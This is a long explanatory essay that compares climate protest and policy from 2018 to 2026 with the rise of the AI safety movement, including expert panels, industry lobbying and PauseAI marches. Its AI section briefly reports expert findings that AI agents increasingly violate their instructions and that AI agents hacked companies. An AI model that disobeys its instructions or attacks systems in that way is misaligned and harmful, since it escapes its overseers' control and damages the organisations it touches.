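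Sunrise probably deserves some credit for making climate the centre of the one big bill Democrats could pass. Biden released his second plan right after he brought the campaigners in, and a party that ranked climate lower might have spent the money on something else. But the bill's contents owed more to insiders. Congress had been giving tax credits to wind farms since 1992, and the act extended and enlarged a tool that officials and companies already knew. Nobody can say how much smaller the act would have been without the protests.

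The Inflation Reduction Act lasted less than three years in its original form. On 4 July 2025, Donald Trump signed an act that ended the credits for electric cars that September and those for home improvements at the end of the year. To qualify for credits, wind and solar projects had to start construction within twelve months or be running by the end of 2027. Supporters had expected Republicans to protect the credits because much of the money went to factories in Republican districts, and 18 House Republicans had asked their leaders in 2024 to keep them. The repeal passed the House by 218 to 214 and would have failed if two more Republicans had voted against it.

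That result is disappointing for both methods. Chief executives and local factory jobs did not keep the Republican votes, much as in 2010, and the youth movement never had any influence over Republicans.

### The citizens' assemblies

XR's demand for a citizens' assembly led six House of Commons committees to commission Climate Assembly UK in June 2019, though it was not the assembly XR had asked for. Its 108 members, chosen by lot to reflect the population, met over six weekends in the first half of 2020. The committees asked them how Britain should reach net zero by 2050, so XR's target of 2025 was never up for discussion. Members supported a tax that rises with how often and how far people fly, an early end to sales of new petrol and diesel cars, and voluntary cuts in meat eating. The government had no duty to respond. In November 2020 it brought forward the ban on new petrol and diesel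 cars, but it had been consulting on that before the assembly reported, and it has still not introduced a tax on frequent flyers.

France's assembly had more power on paper, and it came out of a revolt against climate policy. In November 2018 a planned fuel tax increase set off the yellow vest protests, and President Emmanuel Macron had to abandon the increase. The following spring he announced a Citizens' Convention for the Climate. Its 150 members had to find ways to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". Macron promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament, regulators or a referendum.

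The members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate produced 149 proposals in June 2020 and chose not to reconsider a carbon tax. Macron immediately rejected three, including a lower speed limit on motorways. Ministers and parliament then weakened many of the others. For example, the members wanted to ban domestic flights where a train takes under four hours, but the government and parliament lowered the threshold to two and a half. In early 2021 the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. A climate law passed that August, but the promised referendum never took place.

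Kenward and Brick note that climate assemblies have tended to propose more radical policies than governments do, and that governments have treated the assemblies as advisory. The British and French assemblies fit that description. An assembly can show that ordinary people will accept a tax on flying once they have heard the evidence, but it cannot ensure that the other 67 million people, including nearly all voters, hear it too.

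### Emissions

*The Impacts of Climate Activism* (Thomas-Walters, Scheuch and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 studies and found strong evidence that activism shifts public opinion and media coverage, moderate evidence of effects on voting and on what politicians say, and only suggestive evidence of effects on policy and emissions. Commons Library's summary of the review, also titled *The Impacts of Climate Activism*, notes that most of the studies measure intermediate outcomes rather than direct effects on policy or emissions.

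There is almost no evidence on whether the 2018 and 2019 protests reduced emissions. Climate Emergency Fund cites a study in which American states with more protests had lower emissions, but the study's data end in 2007. Since 2019, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine have changed emissions and energy prices far more than the strikes plausibly could have, so a small effect from the strikes would be very hard to detect.

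If the protests brought Britain's net-zero target forward by a year or two, the benefit depends on whether governments then met it, and in 2021 and 2022 the Climate Change Committee was still reporting "major failures in delivery". The German and European targets for 2030 are stricter than they were in 2018, and in a few years researchers will be able to compare them with measured emissions. The American credits had the largest expected effect. Modellers expected them to bring the country's emissions to around 40% below the 2005 level by 2030, compared with around 30% without them, but Congress cut back the credits before most of that reduction could happen.

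## 2019–2026: Road blockades, prosecutions and political reversal

Extinction Rebellion's second rebellion, in October 2019, drew larger crowds than the one in April and reached more than 60 cities worldwide, according to Carvalho and Gardner. In Britain, many people remember it for the morning of 17 October, when activists climbed onto the roof of a rush-hour underground train at Canning Town, in a mostly working-class part of east London, and angry commuters dragged them off. The trains run on electricity, and many XR members had opposed the plan. Waging Nonviolence (2022) judged that this kind of action was probably bad for XR, and perhaps for the whole British climate movement, because it made activists look like privileged middle-class people.

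A few months later, the pandemic made it impossible to gather the thousands of people needed to occupy central London, but a few dozen can block a motorway. Roger Hallam, who had wanted XR to fill the police cells, helped to found two groups that worked this way, Insulate Britain and Just Stop Oil. Each had one specific demand, whereas XR had asked for net zero by 2025. Similar groups in other countries joined them in a network called A22, and the Climate Emergency Fund partly funded many of them.

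### Three groups and their demands

In September 2021, Insulate Britain's supporters began sitting on the M25, the motorway around London, and gluing their hands to the road. They wanted the government to pay for insulating all social housing by 2025 and to plan to do the same for every home by 2030. The authorities obtained injunctions against them, and in November judges jailed nine people for breaking one. By February 2022 the group had admitted it had failed to move the government, and many of its supporters went on to join Just Stop Oil.

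Just Stop Oil wanted the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. In April 2022 its supporters blocked oil terminals and climbed onto tankers. On 28 April about 35 of them sabotaged petrol pumps at two motorway service stations, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Just Stop Oil*. The group later chose targets that had less to do with oil but drew more media attention. Two supporters threw soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* that October, others climbed gantries above the M25 in November, and in July 2023 the group interrupted Wimbledon and the Proms. In March 2025 it announced that it would stop disruptive protest, saying it had won.

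Germany's Last Generation grew out of a hunger strike before the 2021 federal election. It first blocked roads to demand a law against food waste. Later it asked for a 100 km/h speed limit on motorways, a permanent €9 monthly ticket for public transport, and a citizens' assembly to plan the end of fossil fuels by 2030. Streyczek (2025), in *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support*, counted 619 of its protests in 78 cities in 2022 and 2023, with a median of about ten participants. Last Generation gave up road blockades in January 2024, and a year later its members dropped the name and split into successor groups. By then, the government had not fully granted any of its main demands.

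### Did Just Stop Oil win?

Labour took office in July 2024 and stopped licensing new oil and gas fields, which was roughly what Just Stop Oil had asked for. Climate Emergency Fund, which had helped pay for the campaign, credits the protesters in *Just Stop Oil wins its core demand*, noting that Labour confirmed its pledge to end new licences in spring 2023, a year after the protests began.

Labour had other reasons for banning new licences, some of which predated Just Stop Oil. In May 2021 the International Energy Agency published a path to net zero that needed no new oil and gas fields. That autumn, Labour opposed the Cambo field near Shetland, which a separate campaign was trying to stop. North Sea production had also been falling for two decades, which made new licences easier to give up. The ban is also less strict than the slogan, since in November 2025 the government decided to allow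 some new drilling next to existing fields.

The best evidence for the group's influence concerns attention. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Oscar Berglund, Colin Davis and Samuel Finnerty counted 106 British newspaper articles that mentioned oil or gas licences in March 2023 and 1,304 in August. The increase followed a surge in coverage of Just Stop Oil, but on 31 July the Conservative government had also announced more than 100 new licences, which would have drawn heavy coverage anyway. Ministers repeatedly mentioned the protesters when they defended the policy, and Grant Shapps, the energy secretary, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". The group probably helped to turn licensing into a party-political dispute, but the researchers think it is impossible to say whether either party would otherwise have taken a different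 position.

There is little sign that Just Stop Oil persuaded the public. Of 250 people questioned in July 2023, 83% had heard of the group but only 7% could say roughly what it wanted. In national polls that May, more people supported a ban on new oil and gas licences than opposed one, but by the end of July 42% thought it right to issue licences and 27% thought it wrong. Opinion had moved back towards a ban by February 2025.

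Most of the people who changed their minds had voted Conservative in 2019, so Berglund and colleagues think the cause was the government's argument about depending on Russian energy. That seems likely, although Shapps's slogan may also have put some of these voters off the ban by tying it to people they couldn't stand. Only 4% of Conservative voters had a favourable view of Just Stop Oil. (Davis and Finnerty have belonged to other civil disobedience groups.)

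The group could get into the papers almost whenever it wanted, but it had little control over what they printed. Most of the sampled articles from April 2022 quoted an activist, but by June 2023 that share had roughly halved. The *Daily Mail* used "eco-zealots" in 792 of 2,506 articles that mentioned the group. It also ran admiring pieces about vigilantes who sawed down the cameras that enforce London's charge on polluting cars, so law-breaking can't have been its main objection to the group.

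### Disliked radicals and their better-liked allies

Social Change Lab, a British research group, learned in advance that Just Stop Oil would block the M25 for a week in November 2022. Markus Ostarek and colleagues had the polling company YouGov question the same 1,415 people before and after the blockade. Social Change Lab reported that support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

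The rise could also have come from news coverage of that year's UN climate conference, which opened just before the blockade. The researchers therefore checked whose views had changed, and found that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown more also tended to warm more to Friends of the Earth. These people did not become more supportive of climate policies, though they probably would have if the conference were the explanation.

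This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but someone who starts following climate news will hear more about both groups. The survey also asked about the two groups together, which may have sharpened the contrast. Average support for Friends of the Earth rose only slightly, from 4.35 to 4.41 on the survey's scale.

Simpson and colleagues offer an explanation for this. In their climate experiment, the radical group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars, and participants liked it much less than a peaceful version of the same group. After reading about the radical version, participants rated a moderate group's tactics as less radical (15 out of 100, against 19 for those who had read about the peaceful version), although the description of the moderate group was identical. They also identified with the moderate group more (59 against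 54) and were somewhat more willing to sign its petition or attend its events (53 against 49). People seem to judge a protest group partly by comparing it with other groups they have in mind.

The anglers who blocked the fertiliser depot could have increased support for the conservation society that was collecting signatures, even if 85 of a newspaper's 100 readers came to dislike them. If 40 readers supported the society before the blockade, five more might start to support it because it now seemed sensible rather than a bit extreme, while two supporters might drop out because they decided that all these people were the same. The society would then have 43 supporters. But if opponents convinced enough readers that the two groups were really one, the society would lose more supporters than it gained. Simpson and colleagues warn of this, and Shapps was attempting something similar with Labour.

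*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* also found fairly small, opposite reactions among left- and right-leaning German commenters. Ten more articles in a month about the radical group Last Generation raised the odds of a friendlier comment about the more moderate Fridays for Future by 7% on the left and lowered them by 5% on the right. News articles became less favourable to Fridays for Future after a lot of coverage of that group, but not after coverage of Last Generation. Last Generation therefore apparently helped Fridays for Future in the news by sparing it some fatigue, without making it more popular.

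Other German evidence suggests that disruptive protest harmed the climate movement. A survey by the research group More in Common, reported by Clean Energy Wire, found that support for the movement fell from 68% in 2021 to 34% in May 2023, and that 85% of people rejected Last Generation's blockades. The blockades cannot explain the whole fall, because those two years also brought war in Ukraine, high inflation and a bitter dispute over replacing gas boilers. But a preregistered experiment with more than 11,000 people in Germany found that disruptive tactics reduced climate awareness and support for the protests. The communication researcher Hendrik Meyer says in Climate Matters' *Study of the Month* that Last Generation's actions appear to have had "rather negative outcomes". Meyer and colleagues also found that the group set off an online backlash that right-wing politicians and activists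 could use, according to Climate Matters' *Study of the Month* on social media.

Several studies found that people disliked the protesters but did not turn against their cause. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, gave about 1,700 people in Germany an invented news report in which climate activists demonstrated either in a park beside the transport ministry or on the road next to it. Readers thought worse of the protesters when they blocked the road, but supported their demands just as much. The participants were volunteers recruited online, and they rated the park protest 8 out of 11 on average, so they were probably friendlier to climate activism than most Germans.

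In The Week's *Just Stop Oil*, Davis reports the same pattern from experiments on several causes in Britain, the United States and Poland. In an experiment described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), extreme protests even increased concern about climate change compared with moderate ones.

Streyczek compared Germans interviewed shortly before and after a Last Generation protest in their area. Support for the Greens was 1.3 percentage points higher afterwards. But only 29 protests were isolated enough to use, and the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 7. Green support also rose a day or two before the protests, which suggests that something in the news was influencing both voters and activists.

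Disruption reliably makes people dislike the protesters, but it rarely turns many people against climate action. Whether it helps moderate groups is less certain. The most encouraging British result comes from a single week, while the discouraging German results come from two years of blockades aimed at ordinary drivers. The target may matter too. Social Change Lab also commissioned surveys around the oil terminal blockades of April 2022 and found no loss of support for climate policies, whereas the M25 survey showed a slight, statistically uncertain link between awareness of the group and weaker support.

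### Protest laws and prison sentences

Parliament passed two laws aimed largely at these groups. The Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 gave the police more power to restrict protests and set a maximum of ten years in prison for causing a public nuisance. The Public Order Act 2023 created offences such as tunnelling and obstructing major transport works, with maximum sentences between six months and three years. *On the Virtues of Information Security in the UK Climate Movement* (Brough, Jensen and Albrecht, 2025) describes the 2023 Act's new court orders, which can restrict where a protester goes, whom they contact and how they use the internet.

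Brough and colleagues spent part of 2023 with British climate activists and found them torn between welcoming newcomers and protecting themselves from the police. XR had grown by announcing its blockades and inviting everyone. A group that has to vet its recruits cannot grow that way, so the new laws may have helped keep the radical groups small.

The longest sentences were for public nuisance. In July 2024 a judge sentenced Hallam to five years and four other Just Stop Oil activists to four years each for organising the M25 blockade. One of their lawyers told the Court of Appeal that some of the sentences under review were the highest of their kind in modern British history. In March 2025 the court reduced Hallam's sentence to four years and the others' to between two and a half and three years, holding that the trial judge should have given some weight to their conscientious motives. It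 did not reduce the sentences of the two women who had thrown the soup, the longer of which was two years. Just Stop Oil reported that two people who had climbed the gantries received lighter, suspended sentences of 19 months after pleading guilty.

Berglund and colleagues found in 2023 that only 29% of the British public favoured prison for non-violent but disruptive protest such as blocking a road. But in a 2024 poll about the jailed Just Stop Oil activists specifically, most people approved of their sentences. Ministers had used the group to justify the new protest laws, and the police applied them mainly to the group. The laws are the clearest example of Just Stop Oil's unpopularity hurting other protesters. However, many countries have been toughening their protest laws, and a majority of Britons already supported the 2022 measures before the group's first action.

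German courts mostly imposed fines. Clean Energy Wire reported that arrests and police raids on activists' homes were rising rapidly. Bavaria held some activists in preventive custody for up to 30 days. In May 2023 police searched properties across the country on suspicion that Last Generation was a criminal organisation, and a year later prosecutors in the state of Brandenburg charged five members with forming one. In July 2024 a Berlin court sentenced a man in his sixties to 22 months in prison with no suspension, the heaviest penalty a German climate activist had received until then.

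Harsh treatment won Last Generation little sympathy, though activists have often hoped it would help them as it helped the American civil rights movement. Sprengholz and Meier (2025) studied 1,132 people in Germany and found that telling some of them about the state's strict response did not increase their support for the group. Joly and colleagues had tested a version of their news report in which a driver attacked the protesters, and that made no difference either.

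Some of the court cases have lasted longer than the campaigns. On 19 July 2022, the first day Britain passed 40°C, XR activists broke windows at the London offices of Rupert Murdoch's newspapers. Extinction Rebellion UK's *News UK window-breakers trial postponed* (2025) reports that two of the five defendants had broken the glass and three had pasted up newspaper articles. Their trial was due to start in 2025, but the court had overbooked and moved it to 16 November 2026. Extinction Rebellion UK's *Jury declares protestors not guilty of conspiracy* (2026) reports that on 25 November a jury acquitted all five of conspiracy to commit criminal damage. Alison Fleming, a teacher and one of the five, said that the legal process had been "a punishment in itself".

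### The retreat in Europe

European farmers blocked roads too, and governments gave way to them within weeks. Dutch farmers first drove their tractors to The Hague in October 2019, after a court ruling on nitrogen pollution put pressure on the government to shrink livestock herds. A new farmers' party, BBB, won the provincial elections of March 2023. The following winter, German farmers blocked roads over a plan to end their tax relief on diesel, and French farmers over fuel tax, cheap imports and paperwork. Germany spread its cut over several years and France dropped its tax rise. In February 2024 the European Commission withdrew a proposal to halve pesticide use, which the European Parliament had already rejected, and it soon loosened the environmental conditions attached to farm subsidies.

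The farmers had advantages over the climate groups. They wanted governments to drop a measure, which takes less time than designing and funding a new one. Conservative parties depended on farmers' votes and feared losing them to the far right. Farmers were also defending their own incomes, so the public could easily see why they were angry. Many of their complaints had little to do with climate policy, but green rules were among the easiest things for governments to give up.

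The European Union has since weakened other parts of the Green Deal. It twice delayed a law against importing goods from deforested land, and it excused most companies from new sustainability reports. In December 2025 the Commission proposed softening the 2035 ban on new petrol and diesel cars. But the EU has kept its main targets and added another, to cut emissions 90% from 1990 levels by 2040. Up to 5 percentage points of that cut may come from carbon credits bought abroad, which have the same weakness as Kyoto's.

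### The end of consensus in Britain

In July 2023 the Conservatives narrowly held the outer London seat of Uxbridge after campaigning against the city's charge on polluting cars. That September the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, postponed the ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035. In March 2025 his successor as party leader, Kemi Badenoch, said net zero by 2050 was impossible, and in October she promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. Reform UK, a right-wing party that wants to abandon net zero, led the national polls for much of that year.

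Berglund and colleagues cite research arguing that opponents could attack the net-zero target because it implied rapid change and people associated it with a technocratic elite. It probably helped opponents that the target had passed the Commons without a vote, so few MPs had ever had to defend its cost to their constituents.

### The American withdrawal

The United States has gone much further. Donald Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026. That month he announced that the country would also leave the UNFCCC and the IPCC. In February the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for federal limits on emissions from cars. States and environmental groups challenged the repeal in court. Congress had already cut back the Inflation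 Reduction Act's credits.

A later president could rejoin the Paris Agreement within weeks, as Joe Biden did in 2021. Returning to the UNFCCC may be harder, because lawyers disagree about whether it would need another two-thirds vote in the Senate.

### Protest, costs, prices or party?

The dates rule out the blockades as the main cause of the retreat on climate policy in the United States. Trump first announced that he would leave the Paris Agreement in June 2017, more than a year before Greta Thunberg's first strike, and the parties had been moving apart on climate since the 1990s. Republicans also had no American equivalent of Just Stop Oil to react to. In Europe, Dutch farmers were reacting to a court ruling on nitrogen, and German farmers to a budget cut.

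There is better evidence that the cost of particular policies changed votes. In 2019 Milan banned older diesel cars from most of the city. Italo Colantone and three other political economists compared owners of banned cars with owners of similar cars that were still allowed. The owners of banned cars, who typically lost about €3,750, were about 13 percentage points more likely to vote for the League, a right-wing party that had opposed the ban. Owners who had received compensation from the local government did not switch, and those who switched showed no sign of caring less about the environment, which suggests that they were reacting to the financial loss. This fits the finding by Furuta, Bromley and their co-workers that organised opposition tends to appear after governments adopt environmental policies.

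Russia's invasion of Ukraine made gas so expensive that European governments sped up the building of wind and solar power, but the high prices also made green levies on household bills harder to defend. Opponents could blame high bills on net zero even where gas was the main cause. The oil shock from this year's Iran conflict has helped to reduce fossil emissions, but it has also raised the cost of living, and voters may blame whoever governs.

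Protest probably contributed somewhat to the political reversal. *Growing polarisation around climate change on social media* (2021) found that expressions of climate scepticism on Twitter grew in 2019, and named a backlash against direct action as one possible factor, along with anger at politicians' hypocrisy. But *Measuring climate backlash in Twitter and Reddit archives* (2026) found no general rise in backlash after major climate events. Its results also depended heavily on how backlash was defined. After governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the share of Reddit posts counted as backlash rose by 9 percentage points under a broad definition and fell by half a point under a narrow one.

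The causes of the political reversal in Germany are hard to separate, because Last Generation was most active in 2023, the same year as the dispute over the boiler law. The far-right AfD rose sharply in the polls that summer and could exploit both the protests and the law. The law probably helped the party more, because it threatened homeowners with bills of many thousands of euros.

If the strikes of 2019 helped to bring about stricter targets, they also indirectly brought forward the measures needed to meet them, and some of the anger at those measures. That anger would be a result of the strikes' success, and insiders who had won the same policies quietly would have faced much of it too.

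### The movement in 2026

The organisations behind the mass protests are much weaker than they were. In November 2025, 350.org said its income had fallen by about a quarter and it would suspend work in the United States and several other countries. Fridays for Future still holds climate strikes, but in Germany they now attract tens of thousands of people, compared with the 1.4 million its organisers claimed for 20 September 2019. Thunberg has spent much of her time since 2023 campaigning for Palestinians, which caused a public split with the German branch.

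XR's British branch announced at the start of 2023 that it would stop relying on public disruption. That April it held a large, peaceful gathering in London called The Big One. Berglund and colleagues note that the gathering was at least a hundred times bigger than any Just Stop Oil protest, but newspapers gave more attention to Just Stop Oil's small disruptions that month. XR still has local groups and supports defendants from its earlier actions. Some climate organisers have moved into campaigns about AI.

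Total carbon dioxide emissions are still rising despite the small drop in fossil fuel emissions, and are projected to reach 43.3 billion tonnes this year. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected about 2.8°C of warming this century under existing policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments carried out all their pledges. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, projected warming was 3 to 3.5°C. The agency estimates that the American withdrawal from the agreement will add about 0.1°C.

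## 2023–2026: AI safety moves from expert reports to street protest

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make today's AI possible, signed it. So did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which were building the most capable systems. Industry made no comparable statement in the early years of climate policy, and responded to James Hansen's testimony by forming the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against emissions cuts.

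Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed, but none of those three chief executives did, and no laboratory paused.

That November the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. They also backed an expert assessment of the risks, led by Bengio.

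### The expert panels and the IPCC

Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and two short updates that autumn. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a team of more than 30 writers, published the second edition in February. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. Senior researchers, companies, campaign groups and a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations then received a full draft. The panel "provided technical feedback only", and the writers decided which comments to accept. The British government commissioned the report, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, and the government's AI Security Institute helps to run the secretariat.

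According to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, a General Assembly resolution created a separate UN panel in August 2025, with 40 members serving three-year terms. Euronews (2026) reported that the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Russia and China voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel published its first findings in July in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026).

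| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Unpaid scientists, many nominated by governments | A team of more than 30, led by Bengio | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity |
| Governments' role | Set the scope, review drafts, approve the summary | Nominate reviewers | Appointed the members |
| Agreement needed | No government holds out against any line of the summary | None outside the writing team | Broad consensus among the members |
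| Time to first report | 21 months | 6 months (interim), 14 months (full) | 5 months |

The AI panels work faster because they gave up line-by-line approval, and they badly need the speed. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. An IPCC report takes up to two years to draft and review. In two years at that rate, the tasks would become 11 to 64 times longer.

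The disadvantage is that no government has agreed to any of the text in either report, so any minister can dismiss them as the opinion of foreign academics. In this respect the AI panels are more like the small Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases of 1986, whose members answered to no government, than the IPCC that replaced it. Bengio also chairs one panel, co-chairs the other and signed both 2023 appeals, so opponents can easily present the whole effort as one man's campaign. However, the *Safety Report* carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent his views.

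Line-by-line approval might not have been possible anyway, because requiring every government's consent would have let the United States block any sentence it disliked. The American government wanted an intergovernmental climate panel in 1987 because no officials had been in charge of the science. In 2026 it objected that the mandate of the UN's AI panel went too far and insisted on a recorded vote, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Bengio and colleagues' list of countries that nominated reviewers also includes China but not the United States.

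The two AI panels also differ in scope. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their second edition to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control, and dropped the first edition's treatment of bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The UN panel covers those broader concerns as well as loss of control. It found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that evidence of AI agents violating their instructions is growing. Both groups describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that wait for firm evidence may get it too late to use it.

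### What insiders won and lost

Britain and the United States both announced institutes to test advanced AI around the time of the Bletchley summit. The institutes could not demand access to models, but several companies let them test new systems before release. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish rules for deciding when a model was too dangerous to develop or deploy. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such rules in 2025, but add that most risk management is still voluntary.

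The main legal gain is the European Union's AI Act. Since August 2025 it has required companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to test them for severe risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission proposed the act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so Europe would have had an AI law in any case. But the first draft hardly covered general-purpose models. Lobbying by safety groups plausibly helped to get them included, as did the shock of ChatGPT's release. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying another part of the act, on high-risk uses such as software for choosing job applicants.

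American gains were easier to reverse. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the same day he ordered the second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. At a summit in Paris three weeks later, his vice president, JD Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, though both institutes still test models.

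State legislators went further than Congress. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue those that didn't. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several large investors opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law requiring the biggest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's governor signed a similar one that December. Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill. Trump then told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

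By 2026 the Trump administration had become more interested in safety. That September Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Companies had made the same kind of promise in Seoul, but with less firm dates.

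The AI industry put money into politics early, when the United States had no federal law limiting AI development. In August 2025, investors and technology executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. Even allowing for inflation, that was several times the Global Climate Coalition's recorded spending of $8.3 million between 1994 and 2001. The fund soon picked its first target, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress.

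Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own funds. But the industry is divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. The oil company BP also broke with other companies, but by leaving the Global Climate Coalition, more than seven years after industry founded it.

### From two protesters to several hundred

The protest group PauseAI began in 2023 as an online chat server set up by Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur. It wants an international agreement to stop companies from training more capable general-purpose systems until people know how to control them. Its first demonstration, that May, drew a handful of people. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, describes the first British demonstration, held later that year outside Google DeepMind's London office. Joseph Miller, now the director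 of PauseAI UK, was the only person who joined the organiser, Alistair Stewart.

PauseAI protested at Google DeepMind again in the summer of 2025, this time with a few dozen people, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. The protesters accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises when it released the Gemini 2.5 Pro model.

In September 2025, three people went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices. Guido Reichstadter began first, outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and continued for about a month. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began a few days later outside Google DeepMind. Trazzi stopped after a week for health reasons, and Sheremet stopped after a little more than two weeks. Trazzi had made a fairly modest request. He wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing more advanced models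 if all the other major developers agreed to stop too. Hassabis did not do so during the strike.

The first sizeable march took place in London in late February 2026. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a group founded a few months earlier. Transformer, a publication about AI, estimated 300 people at the peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a meeting afterwards. The marchers walked past the offices of OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind and Google, and briefly held up traffic on a main road.

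Many of the protesters had come for reasons other than extinction risk. Transformer's reporter heard most about data centres and their water use. Three picture-book authors and illustrators attended, and one had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models was dominating AI news that week, but the protesters the reporter asked had not been following it. The organisers had evidently reached well beyond the researchers and software engineers who had worried about AI for years.

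### The Coxon resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher formerly of OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The same day Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a web page by an American protest group, collects these and later statements with their dates. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, called for a slowdown on 10 September, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did the same on 12 September. On 14 September OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that humans could lose control of the future to AI.

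Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's campaign within days, according to Foot. "Suddenly the message clicks," Miller told the paper. The expert panels had warned about loss of control in February and July without any comparable response. Coxon's warning probably drew more of a response because he had given up his job over it, and anyone could understand why somebody would do that. News that fortnight about AI agents hacking companies must also have made his warning more believable.

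As with the IPCC's "12 years", the claim changed as it spread. Foot's article refers to a 10% chance of extinction "by the end of the decade", or about 2030. Hubinger had said "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The estimate was also a personal guess that no expert panel had adopted. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, campaigners who repeated the shorter deadline will face the problem that Asayama and colleagues foresaw for climate.

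PauseAI called an emergency protest. One of the organisers, Laiba Rehman, has suspended her astrophysics degree because she believes AI could cause human extinction within two years, according to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*. A protest then took place outside Downing Street, on Tuesday 15 September according to Foot and on Wednesday 16 September according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). Neither source gives a turnout.

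### The autumn marches and walkout

American protests were often very small. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) includes an Associated Press photo of what the caption calls "a small group" holding signs outside City Hall before a New York City Council hearing on AI safety on 5 October.

The largest American effort was a national walkout on 20 October. Irreplaceable, which had launched in August, asked students and workers to leave their classes and jobs and demand a freeze on AI development. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported rallies in 50 cities and on college campuses. KQED's reporter found about two dozen protesters at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, the city with perhaps the most AI workers in the world.

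Two days beforehand, organisers in Boston expected students from seven universities and colleges, including MIT and Harvard, to gather outside the State House for two hours. That plan doesn't show how many came, so the national total is uncertain. If each of 50 sites had drawn as few people as San Francisco, about 1,200 would have taken part nationwide, but a few big campus rallies could have raised that figure a lot.

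Counting locations rather than people makes a young movement look stronger, as it did for 350.org in 2009. Early climate organisers used events spread across many places to find volunteers, and Irreplaceable may be doing the same. But a legislator in Washington who wants to know whether voters care will learn more from the size of the crowd in their own district than from the number of cities that took part.

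More marches followed on 14 November. A week later, PauseAI held what it called its largest rally, in London. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, puts attendance at around 1,000. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, reports only "hundreds" walking from the BBC to Downing Street. The higher figure may well be the organisers' own. Both are compatible with a crowd in the high hundreds, two or three times the peak of the February march.

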